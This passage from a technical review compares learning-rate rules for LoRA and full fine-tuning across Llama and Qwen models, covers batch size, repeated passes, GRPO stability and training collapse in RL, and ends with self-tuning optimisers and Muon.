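| Llama 3.1, 70B | 8,192 | $1.7\times10^{-5}$ | $1.7\times10^{-4}$ | 6.0 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1,024 | $5.3\times10^{-5}$ | $5.3\times10^{-4}$ | 1.9 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 4,096 | $4.7\times10^{-5}$ | $4.7\times10^{-4}$ | 2.1 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 5,120 | $4.6\times10^{-5}$ | $4.6\times10^{-4}$ | 2.2 |

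From width 2,048 to 8,192, Tinker's formula lowers the learning rate about threefold for Llama but only 10% for Qwen. For Qwen, it therefore matches Baseten's finding that the rate is practically flat. For Llama, the two rules diverge as models get wider. Baseten's sweep stopped at 8 billion weights and covered a twofold range of Llama widths, over which the formula lowers the rate by a factor of only 1.7. Baseten's grid would probably have missed a change that small. Someone who applied the flat rule to the 70-billion-weight Llama would train at six times the rate Tinker recommends, in the family that had already proved less stable.

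The two exponents are too loosely determined to be treated as measured laws for the two families. To fit them, Thinking Machines interpolated between the points of each sweep to predict the loss at any rate, then chose the parameters with the lowest total loss over the 14 models. This finds rates that work well, but where the loss barely changes with the rate, it hardly constrains the exponent. If both families followed the square-root rule, with $P = 0.5$ and the same base rate, the recommendation for the 70-billion-weight Llama would rise from $1.7\times10^{-4}$ to $2.5\times10^{-4}$, and that for the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 would fall from $4.6\times10^{-4}$ to $3.1\times10^{-4}$. No rate in the table would change by more than a factor of 1.5.

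Some sweeps in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 09* suggest that this matters little. All used LoRA on Tülu 3, with 780 steps and a batch size of 128. The table shows the pairs of runs that differ only in learning rate.

| Model | Rank | Lower rate: test loss | Higher rate: test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4 | $4\times10^{-4}$: 0.4826 | $10^{-3}$: 0.4904 |
| Nemotron Nano, 30B | 64 | $2\times10^{-4}$: 0.5501 | $4\times10^{-4}$: 0.5449 |
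| Nemotron Super, 120B | 64 | $4\times10^{-4}$: 0.4776 | $10^{-3}$: 0.4767 |

Being off by a factor of 2 to 2.5 raised the loss by 0.001 to 0.008 nats. If the loss curve is roughly a parabola on a logarithmic axis, being off by a factor of 1.5 would raise it by about 0.002 nats or less. The formula's good performance is therefore not evidence for or against the square-root rule.

The results for these models also don't suggest that larger ones need lower rates. DeepSeek V3.1, with 671 billion weights, did best at the same rate as the 30-billion-weight Nemotron, and the 120-billion-weight Nemotron did best at a higher one. The higher rate's advantage was slight, though, and the lower rate did better on training loss (0.5330, against 0.5348 at the higher rate).

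Thinking Machines Lab has not extended the formula to either family. As of July 2026, the function that computes it, documented in the lab's *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr*, covered only Llama and Qwen and returned an error for other models.

For the two covered families, the company states that the formula gives less than 0.5% regret across different datasets, batch sizes and ranks. It measures regret as a fraction of the best loss, so at a loss of 0.69 nats this is about 0.0035 nats. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Sweep case study*, the formula gives $2.86\times10^{-4}$ for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best of six rates in a sweep was $3\times10^{-4}$. The neighbouring rates in the sweep were $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, so the match is known only to within a factor of about 1.8. In its newer tutorial, the company still tells users to start with a small sweep of three rates and two ranks.

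### Ten times or thirty-three times

The two groups nearly agree on the learning rate for full fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, Tinker's formula gives $2.9\times10^{-5}$ and Baseten recommends $3\times10^{-5}$. The gap between 10 and 33 comes mostly from LoRA, where Baseten's rate is two to three and a half times higher than Tinker's on the models Baseten tested.

Coarse grids could account for much of this. If Baseten's full fine-tuning rates were also about a factor of three apart, its true optimum there lies between $1.7\times10^{-5}$ and $5.5\times10^{-5}$. Combined with the range for LoRA, that allows a ratio of LoRA to full fine-tuning rates anywhere from 10 to 100. Coarse grids might even explain the apparent disagreement over Llama-3.1-8B, where one group found $3\times10^{-4}$ best and the other found $10^{-3}$ best. If the optimum is near $5.5\times10^{-4}$, about halfway between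 them, a small difference in data would be enough to change which rate did best.

But a ratio of 10 is at the end of that range, so something else in the set-ups probably differs too. The LoRA multiplier isn't a likely cause, since both groups used $\alpha = 32$ and rank should then matter little. Run length might contribute, because Thinking Machines suspects a ratio of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps, but only Baseten's runs at batch size 64 were that short, with 78 steps. Batch size should have the opposite effect, because smaller batches usually call for lower rates, and Baseten used batches of 8 to 64 while Tinker's published sweeps used 128.

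Averaging the learning rate over the schedule brings the two groups' LoRA rates close together, but not their full fine-tuning rates. With cosine decay, Baseten's LoRA rate of 0.001 averages 0.0005, close to Tinker's $4.7\times10^{-4}$ for Qwen3-8B. The same correction halves Baseten's full fine-tuning rate to $1.5\times10^{-5}$, well below Tinker's $4.7\times10^{-5}$, and leaves Baseten's ratio of LoRA rate to full fine-tuning rate at 33. The schedule could change this ratio only if LoRA benefits more from decay than full fine-tuning does. That is possible, since $B$ starts at zero and LoRA's effective step grows during training, but neither group ran the comparison.

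Thinking Machines has given quite different ratios between the LoRA and full fine-tuning learning rates. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, an older Tinker guide, recommends multiplying the full fine-tuning rate by 20 to 100, with factors of 32 for the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 and 128 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1. These factors are the models' widths divided by 64, which is the theoretical ratio $n/2\alpha$ that the company's sweeps contradicted. The current function, documented in Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lora_lr_over_full_finetune_lr*, returns 10 for every model and every $\alpha$. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, applying the old factor to today's base rate would give a LoRA rate of 0.0021 instead of 0.00017.

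For a new model, the lower ratio is the safer starting point because training can fail abruptly above the optimum, as it did in the Llama runs at 0.003. The choice is less risky on Qwen3, where a sweep over $3\times10^{-4}$, $5\times10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ would cover both recommendations.

### Batch size and the amount of data

A good batch size seems to carry over between models more easily than between datasets. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, fine-tuned Llama 2 models on math problems and swept the learning rate separately for each batch size. Accuracy varied with batch size in much the same way on the 7- and 13-billion-weight models, and at ranks from 32 to 256. Across datasets of 25,000 to 200,000 examples, the larger ones tolerated larger batches. They therefore recommend tuning batch size on a smaller model at a low rank, but with the full dataset.

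The advice about the dataset is better supported than the advice about the model. The two Llama 2 models differ less than twofold in size, which is a short distance from which to conclude that the effect doesn't depend on scale. Lee and Lee also offer a theoretical argument based on the gradient noise scale, an estimate of the batch size beyond which extra examples per step bring little benefit. In a simple linear model with $N$ examples and rank $r$, they derive an expected noise scale of

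$$\frac{rN}{r-2}.$$

Raising the rank from 32 to 256 changes this by only 6%, while doubling $N$ doubles it. But the formula can't predict a useful batch size for a real task. The labels in their model are random and unrelated to the inputs, so there is nothing to learn, and the formula gives a batch about as large as the whole dataset.

Like mistuned learning rates, mistuned batch sizes can distort comparisons between methods. Lee and Lee found that PiSSA beat MiLoRA at large batch sizes and lost to it at small ones, so each method did better at the batch sizes its inventors had used. Batch size alone changed accuracy by more than 10%, and plain LoRA at its best batch size beat both variants.

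The results on batch size for LoRA conflict less than Lee and Lee's framing suggests. They present their work as a challenge to the idea, which they attribute to Thinking Machines, that smaller batches are always better. Thinking Machines tested batch size on 10,000 reasoning examples and found that LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning as batches grew, regardless of rank. O'Neill and colleagues, with 5,000 examples, got the best results at a batch size of 8 on leasing and 16 on docs. Lee and Lee's standard dataset had 100,000 examples. With a single pass over the data, a larger batch means fewer steps, so a small dataset runs short of steps at a smaller batch size than a large one does.

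Tinker's suggested batch size of 128 can give too few training steps on a small dataset. Thinking Machines advises at least 100 steps and says that 1,000 or more usually works best, but one pass over 5,000 examples at that batch size gives only 39. The company says it isn't confident about its batch-size advice. Smaller batches don't necessarily take longer. In Baseten's timing tests, one pass over the data took the same time, to within about 10%, at every batch size from 8 to 64.

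In principle, the learning rate should change with the batch size, $B$. Thinking Machines says that for small batches the best rate grows as $\sqrt B$, but warns that this doesn't always hold in fine-tuning. The rule predicts a 2.8-fold increase between batch sizes of 8 and 64, which is again too small for Baseten's grid to detect reliably.

The amount of data might also shift the best learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues tripled the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and the loss fell by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security at all three sizes. They kept the rate at 0.001 throughout, so they couldn't tell whether another would have worked better with more data. In the OpenEuroLLM pretraining runs, the best rate at a fixed batch size fell roughly as $D^{-0.25}$, where $D$ is the amount of data. Under that rule, tripling the data lowers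 the best rate by a factor of 1.3, which would make little difference here.

### Repeated passes and the schedule

Tests on a small model can also mislead about how many passes to make over the data. In Baseten's runs on 5,000 examples, held-out loss reached its minimum by about two passes and then rose. After eight passes, it had risen by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Loss rose faster for the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 than for the 8-billion-weight models, so results from the small model would overstate the harm from extra passes in the larger ones.

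Loss was also a poor guide to the effects of those extra passes. Scores on the trained task held steady or improved through eight passes, but general instruction-following often got worse. On the support dataset, the fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, after two passes and 0.34 after eight. Some of this damage seems to come from keeping the learning rate high for too long. In a single comparison of eight-pass runs on Qwen3-8B, a constant rate gave a slightly lower final loss than a decaying rate (0.13 versus 0.14) but a much lower IFEval score (0.15 versus 0.39).

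## Learning rates and stability in reinforcement learning

In SFT, the training examples do not depend on the model's outputs, so an update that is too large makes the model worse but does not affect the quality of the next batch. In RLVR, the model generates its own training data, so a bad update also makes the next batch of answers worse, and worse answers provide a weaker training signal.

### How GRPO turns answers into updates

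Most RLVR studies of learning rates use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt, the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and a checker gives answer $i$ a reward $R_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

This number is the answer's advantage. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training maximises

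$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the model generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1. The last term, the KL penalty, pulls the model back towards the one it started from, and $\beta$ sets how hard.

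Neither clipping nor the KL penalty limits the size of a single step. If the optimiser takes one step per batch of fresh answers, every ratio is 1 when it computes the gradient, so clipping does nothing. The KL penalty only acts once the model has drifted. Many teams leave it out, and a strong one can reduce accuracy. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$ for a 7-billion-weight model, but in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) the same value significantly reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-weight model.

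Comparing answers within groups makes a collapse hard to reverse. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight answers per prompt and a 25% success rate, about 90% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, but that share falls to about 8% if one bad step cuts the success rate to 1%.

### The Llama-3.1-8B sweeps

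Chen and colleagues ran GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B with 500 GSM8K problems, eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. Full fine-tuning and a rank-256 adapter with random $B$ both did well at a learning rate of about $3.8\times10^{-6}$. At four times that rate, $1.5\times10^{-5}$, training and test rewards fell to nearly zero. For SFT on the same model, O'Neill and colleagues recommend $3\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning, twice the rate at which the RL rewards collapsed.

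At the good learning rate, the model first learned the required format, then learned to solve the problems, and then shortened its solutions. At the high rate, it was soon repeating the word "total" until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens.

That failure also slowed training, because the time for a step depends on how many tokens the model generates. At the good rate, answers shrank from around 1,000 tokens to around 200 by step 100, and a step took 4 to 5 seconds. In the failed runs, answers stayed at the limit and a step took 15 to 22 seconds. Across the sweep, poor rates made training take two to four times as long. The worst settings in an RL sweep can therefore take the longest to run, so it is more important to stop bad runs early. However, a failed run can also have fast steps. At $3.1\times10^{-5}$, the model with the random-$B$ adapter stopped after about two tokens per answer.

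Thinking Machines tested a range of learning rates on the same Llama model, using GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. LoRA reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1, and did well over a wider range of rates. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset. The company thinks tiny adapters succeed because each answer provides only about one bit of information (right or wrong). Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the Llama model has 3 million weights.

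This argument explains why a small adapter is enough, but not why it works across a wider range of learning rates. That range may depend on the set-up. Thinking Machines used $\alpha = 32$, while Chen and colleagues' SFT runs, which used random $A$ and $\alpha = 1$, had little room to raise the learning rate above the best value.

### Long answers and the safe step

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, derived how large a step can safely be. They consider one prompt that the model answers correctly with probability $J$, and an update that moves the weights a total distance $\eta$. Some changes to the weights make right answers more likely and others make wrong answers more likely. The difference between the average directions of the two is the "gradient gap", and $\Delta\mu$ measures how far the update points along it. If we drop a smaller term, their result is

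$$\Delta \ln\frac{J}{1-J} \;\ge\; \Delta\mu\,\eta \;-\; \frac{c\,T}{1-J}\,\eta^2,$$

where $T$ is the typical answer length and $c$ depends on how strongly a single token's probability responds to the weights. The first term on the right is progress and the second is possible overshoot. Progress is guaranteed when

$$\eta < \frac{\Delta\mu\,(1-J)}{c\,T}.$$

Doubling the length of the answers halves this limit. The limit is a tenth as high for a question the model gets right 95% of the time as for one it gets right half the time, if nothing else changes. A hard question can also have a low limit if its right and wrong answers lead to such similar changes that $\Delta\mu$ is small.

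The dependence on length is not just an artefact of a cautious proof. Suk and Duan constructed a problem in which every update points in the right direction, yet a step size above a threshold drives the success rate to zero, and for long answers the threshold falls in proportion to length. This happens because wrong answers are more varied than right ones, so a large step can raise the probability of some of them by much more than the gradient predicts. Suk and Duan have no matching result for the dependence on the success rate, so a run that exceeds the limit on an easy question may just stop improving.

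GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length $T$, so the step depends on $T$ as the theory requires. It also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the step grow relative to the limit as $\sqrt{J/(1-J)}$, where $J$ is the success rate. This factor is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 3 at 90% and about 10 at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that this growth may be why training stalls short of a perfect score.

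These scalings rely on a smaller gradient producing a smaller step, but AdamW largely cancels the gradient's overall scale. With AdamW, dividing by length therefore mainly changes the balance between long and short answers. If all the answers get longer during a run, AdamW's steps will probably stay about the same size while the safe step shrinks. Suk and Duan's GRPO runs on a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 maths model support a different part of the theory, the predicted link between accuracy and accumulated progress along the gradient gap.

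### Larger batches need higher rates, up to a point

A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the gradient, so while noise dominates, the typical gradient size falls as $1/\sqrt B$ for a batch of $B$ answers. AdamW divides by that size, so the useful part of each step is proportional to $\eta\sqrt B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. But the number of steps from a fixed number of answers falls as $1/B$. Progress per answer is therefore proportional to $\eta/\sqrt B$, which stays constant if $\eta$ grows as $\sqrt B$.

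In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. They started from a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ at 128 prompts per step, with eight answers to each, and used the rule to rescale it for batches of 64 to 4,096 prompts. For batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, accuracy plotted against the number of answers used followed nearly the same curve. The runs with 2,048 and 4,096 prompts did not follow that curve.

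The gradients stopped following the rule at about the same batch size. Up to 1,024 prompts, their size fell almost exactly as the rule assumes, with an exponent of −0.47 instead of −0.5. From 2,048 to 4,096 prompts, it fell by only 18%, compared with the 29% expected from pure noise. Li and colleagues changed only the learning rate, so a different rate or other optimiser settings might still make the largest batches work.

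Raising the batch size without raising the learning rate made training less efficient. At 256 prompts, a run that kept the learning rate used for 128 needed 67% more answers to reach the target accuracy. It also took more time, even though the hardware generated answers faster. With rescaled learning rates, larger batches cut the time to the target by up to 29%. The relevant batch size was the total number of answers, since halving the number of prompts and doubling the answers to each gave similar curves at the same learning rate.

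### Adapters that suit SFT and collapse in RLVR

PiSSA and plain LoRA perform about equally well in SFT when the learning rate is set separately for each, but in RLVR the choice of starting values can decide whether training works at all. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares more than a dozen methods on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, all trained with a variant of GRPO at a constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

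| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No RL training | 40.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |
| LoRA | 42.5 |
| LoRA+ | 43.9 |
| DoRA | 46.6 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 |

PiSSA starts from the strongest components of the pretrained weights, and MiLoRA from the weakest. Yin and colleagues argue that RLVR naturally changes weights away from the strongest components, so a method that forces changes onto those components conflicts with RLVR. This explanation fits PiSSA better than MiLoRA, which was meant to leave the strongest components alone.

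Step size could account for both. Unlike plain LoRA, PiSSA starts with sizeable values in both matrices, so changes to either take effect immediately. The collapse was also worse for PiSSA, which needed a lower learning rate than MiLoRA in Lee and colleagues' SFT experiments. In *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the gradient and the KL divergence exploded as these variants collapsed, and that lowering the learning rate during training could mitigate the problem. They also found that scaling the starting matrices by the strength of the components adds to the instability caused by the choice of components.

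If step size is the cause, RLVR tolerates only much smaller steps than SFT does. On the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, PiSSA's best learning rate for SFT was about $2\times10^{-4}$, twenty times the rate at which its RLVR run failed. The models and adapter settings differed, so the factor of twenty means little, but a developer can't assume that a set-up that is safe for SFT is also safe for RL.

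The smaller gaps in the table are harder to interpret because LoRA and full fine-tuning were both trained at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, so this probably put it at a disadvantage. The shared rate may also explain why Yin and colleagues found rank-1 adapters too small for RLVR, while Thinking Machines, which tuned the rate for each rank, found that these adapters matched full fine-tuning. However, Yin and colleagues did vary the learning rate in follow-up runs and report that their conclusions held.

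### When training and generation software disagree

RLVR systems usually run two programs, one that generates answers quickly and one that computes gradients. Both use the same weights but add numbers in different orders, so rounding errors lead them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The gradient calculation assumes the answers were sampled from the model being trained, but they come from a slightly different distribution.

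In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Its accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the gap between the two programs' probabilities widened. The gap stayed small at $10^{-7}$. Plain rounding error shouldn't depend on the learning rate, so they concluded that training had moved the weights to a region where the model amplifies these errors. They suspect that such regions are sharply curved but did not measure the curvature.

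Runs in FP16, which is more precise than BF16, collapsed in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues also tried several versions of importance sampling, which reweights the answers to correct for the mismatch. Most versions only delayed the collapse, but one prevented it.

The mismatch matters more in longer answers, because each token adds its own error and changes the text that later tokens depend on. Zhang and colleagues proved that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length. Early in their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, which raises that bound by a factor of 9 to 16. The actual error may grow more slowly than the bound.

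They used this jump in length as a warning signal. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value, and the interval is 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurs. The schedule stabilised both models they tested and raised their peak accuracy:

| Model | Jump in length | Interval that worked best | Other intervals tried |
|---|---|---|---|
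| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 204 steps | 125 was stable, 250 collapsed later |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 160 steps | 100 did little harm, 204 lowered accuracy |

The factor of 1.8 is based on only these few runs, but lowering the rate too early did little harm, so the factor doesn't need to be exact. The signal won't work everywhere. In Chen and colleagues' GSM8K runs, answers started near the length limit and became shorter as the model improved, so a healthy run would never have triggered it.

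### Are larger models less stable?

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of sizes in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights on maths problems with identical GRPO settings, including a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, $\beta = 0.001$ and answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Test error fell smoothly at every size, and a formula fitted to models of up to 32 billion weights predicted the 72-billion-weight model's progress well. The same settings also worked on Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion weights, a range in which width grows fourfold.

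A shared learning rate that is stable at every model size may not be the best rate for any of them. This one may have been low enough to be safe at every size, since Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-weight Llama did well at nearly four times that rate. Tan and colleagues also found that the gain in learning efficiency from extra size flattens above 32 billion weights. They attribute this to scale itself, but a learning rate that suited the largest model less well could produce the same pattern.

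The result still casts doubt on the practice of lowering RL learning rates for larger models. Tan and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama at ten times the rate Ai2 used for its Tülu 3 model of that size, though from a different starting checkpoint. Ai2 had also used a batch nearly three times as large for its 70-billion-parameter model as for its 8-billion-parameter one. Under the square-root rule, the rate should therefore have risen from $3\times10^{-7}$ to about $5\times10^{-7}$, but Ai2 lowered it to $10^{-7}$. This fits Lambert and colleagues' suspicion that their larger model barely changed because the rate was too low.

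Size alone can't explain the collapses either. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-weight model collapsed and Tan and colleagues' 72-billion-weight model did not. The smaller model could write answers twice as long, had no KL penalty and came from a different model family. Any of these could matter more than the number of weights.

For SFT there is better evidence that larger models need lower learning rates. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, fully fine-tuned four Qwen3 models on the Tülu 3 data, trying rates a factor of two apart. The best rate was $4\times10^{-5}$ for the model with 1.7 billion weights, $2\times10^{-5}$ for those with 4 and 8 billion, and $10^{-5}$ for the one with 14 billion. It fell fourfold while width grew 2.5-fold, somewhat more than the $1/n$ rule predicts.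 This result conflicts with O'Neill and colleagues' single rate for all sizes. Zhao and colleagues' GRPO experiments stopped at 4 billion weights, too small a range to check for the same trend in RL.

Those experiments show that a rule for converting one optimiser's learning rate into another's can fail to carry over from SFT to RL. AdamW's best rate was generally equal to or higher than Muon's in SFT, but in GRPO Muon worked best at two to four times AdamW's rate. When each used its own rate, the two optimisers reached similar maths scores.

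Settings other than the learning rate can also depend on model size. Wu, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to plan trips by calling search tools, testing four ways of rewarding them (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of test trips that met every requirement.

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for each requirement met | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
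| Credit for each complete group of requirements | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Credit only for complete success | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Detailed credit first, then only complete success | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The staged reward was the best choice for the two smaller models and the worst for the largest. A developer who picked it on the 1.5-billion-weight model would lose 5.8 points by using it on the 7-billion-weight model. The smaller models also did better with versions of GRPO that encourage more exploration, while the largest did better with the standard version. Here the larger model needed less help, whereas one would expect it to need more if size made RL fragile.

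Many models above 30 billion weights are mixtures of experts, in which a router picks a few experts for each token. A tiny rounding difference can change the router's choice. When this happens, the training program sends the token through different weights from those that generated it, which widens the gap between the training and generation programs, as *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies this as the main source of instability in such models. Its remedy, called routing replay, records the experts used during generation and reuses them in training.

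But routing differences don't always cause problems. *Relax* (2026) describes RL runs on the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 mixture, with and without replay, on two software systems. Replay reduced the mismatch by about 38%, but the reward curve was the same in all four cases. Li and colleagues' runs on a version of that model also remained stable at learning rates up to $2.8\times10^{-6}$.

Another remedy gives less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted. In *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a minimum weight of 0.5 or 0.8 worked about equally well, but 0.2 suppressed too much of the learning signal, so the remedy adds one more setting to choose. None of this is strong evidence about the effect of size itself, since the 30-billion-parameter mixture is no wider than the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

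A developer who tunes RL on a small dense model and then trains a large mixture of experts may change the answer length, router and software as well as the model size. A trial run of the large model would test these changes together, but a short trial could miss a late collapse. Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model started writing longer answers at about step 110 and collapsed almost 200 steps later, so a 150-step trial would have ended too early.

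## Training methods meant to need less tuning

Default formulas and searches through a model's last block make it easier to choose a learning rate, but the developer still has to choose one. Some researchers have tried to remove that choice. Self-tuning optimisers estimate a good step size during training. Muon limits how much an update can change a layer's output, which might let one learning rate suit many widths. Evolution strategies learn from random changes to the weights instead of from gradients.

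### Optimisers that estimate their own step size

Theory gives plain gradient descent a best constant learning rate when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting weights $\theta_0$ to the best ones, and $g_t$ the gradient at step $t$. Over $T$ steps, the loss exceeds its minimum by an average of at most

$$\frac1T\left(\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|g_t\|^2\right).$$

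Larger steps cover the distance sooner, which shrinks the first term, but they overshoot more, which raises the second. The sum of the two terms is smallest at $\eta = D/\sqrt{\sum\|g_t\|^2}$. A program can add up the squared gradient norms during training, but $D$ is unknown.

Ivgi, Hinder and Carmon (2023), in *DoG is SGD's Best Friend*, replaced $D$ with the greatest distance the weights have travelled so far. Their rule, Distance over Gradients, is

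$$\eta_t = \frac{\max_{i\le t}\|\theta_i-\theta_0\|}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\le t}\|g_i\|^2}}.$$

At the first step the distance is zero, so the rule uses a small starting value instead. The table shows a case where that value is 0.001 and every gradient has length 2 and points the same way.

| Step | Distance so far | Root of summed squares | Learning rate | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 (starting value) | 2.00 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
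| 2 | 0.0010 | 2.83 | 0.00035 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.0017 | 3.46 | 0.00049 | 0.0027 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 6.32 | 0.0032 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.217 | 8.94 | 0.024 | 0.266 |

While the gradients point in similar directions, the distance grows faster than the root, so the learning rate rises. Once the gradients start to cancel, the distance stops growing but the root keeps rising, so the learning rate decays roughly as $1/\sqrt t$. The starting value hardly matters as long as it is small, because the rule outgrows it within a few dozen steps.

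DoG performed nearly as well as plain gradient descent with a tuned learning rate on a range of vision and language fine-tuning tasks. A version with a separate rate for each layer generally outperformed tuned gradient descent and came close to tuned Adam. This is a limited success for language models, because tuned Adam is the standard that a new method has to beat.

D-Adaptation, which Defazio and Mishchenko introduced in 2023, estimates $D$ from the gradients and works with Adam. If the loss is convex and $\theta^*$ are the best weights, $g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)$ is never negative. Adding this up over the run and rearranging gives

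$$D \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_t g_t\cdot(\theta_0-\theta_t)}{\left\|\sum_t g_t\right\|}.$$

D-Adaptation starts with a tiny estimate of the distance from the initial weights to the solution, and raises it whenever a lower bound computed during training exceeds it. Prodigy, by the same two researchers, gives more weight to recent gradients, so early steps taken when the estimate was far too small slow it down less.

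Schedule-Free (Defazio, Yang and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a decaying learning-rate schedule, so the developer needn't know in advance how long the run will last. It takes ordinary steps with one copy of the weights, keeps a running average of that copy, and computes gradients at a point between the two. The averaging replaces the decay, but the developer still has to choose the learning rate.

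None of these methods chooses the batch size, the number of passes over the data, the adapter's rank or which blocks to train. They also can't balance learning the new task against forgetting, because they use only the training loss. Their guarantees don't apply even approximately in RLVR, because the data change with the model.

Low numerical precision could cause a worse problem. DoG, D-Adaptation and Prodigy all begin with very small steps and take larger ones after the weights have moved. If the program stores the weights in BF16 without a master copy in FP32, rounding will discard most of those first steps. DoG would then measure almost no movement in the weights and might never increase its step size. This is an inference from DoG's formula. Keeping an FP32 master copy would avoid the problem.

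Self-tuning optimisers also have little to improve where a default learning rate already works well. At a batch size of 16, O'Neill and colleagues' fixed LoRA learning rate of 0.001 had an average regret of 0.0008 nats, so even a perfect self-tuning optimiser could have lowered the loss by only that much on average. Such optimisers would be more useful for full fine-tuning or an unfamiliar model, where defaults are less reliable.

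### Muon and the size of an update

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches an input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon averages recent gradients, then keeps the directions of the resulting matrix and sets every singular value to approximately one. To do this, it applies a polynomial a few times (five by default), which needs only matrix multiplication.

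In principle, Muon's learning rate should need no correction for width in square layers, which have equally many inputs and outputs. O'Neill and colleagues explain that if $y = Wx$ and a Muon update stretches any input by at most a factor of $\eta$, the output changes by at most $\eta\|x\|$. In a square layer, the resulting limit on the change in a typical output entry is the same at any width. A fully aligned AdamW step, by contrast, can stretch an input by a factor of $\eta n$, so its effect grows with the width $n$.

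A common way of scaling Muon loses part of that benefit. The squared entries of an $n$ by $n$ matrix whose singular values are all one add up to $n$, so a typical entry is $1/\sqrt n$. O'Neill and colleagues used a version that multiplies the update by about $\sqrt n$ so that its typical entry matches an AdamW step. The largest stretch is then about $\eta\sqrt n$, which doubles when the width goes from 1,024 to 4,096. In Ghosh and colleagues' pretraining runs, Muon's best learning rate also changed more with width than Adam's did.

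O'Neill and colleagues compared AdamW and Muon in full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, using their four customer datasets, a batch size of 16 and one pass over the data. They tried learning rates from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ for AdamW and from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ for Muon. Muon's lowest loss was equal to or lower than AdamW's on every dataset, but the difference was at most 0.012 nats. The customers' judges scored the two about equally. Models trained with Muon scored an average of 0.09 higher on IFEval, though this result is based on only one checkpoint per optimiser and dataset.

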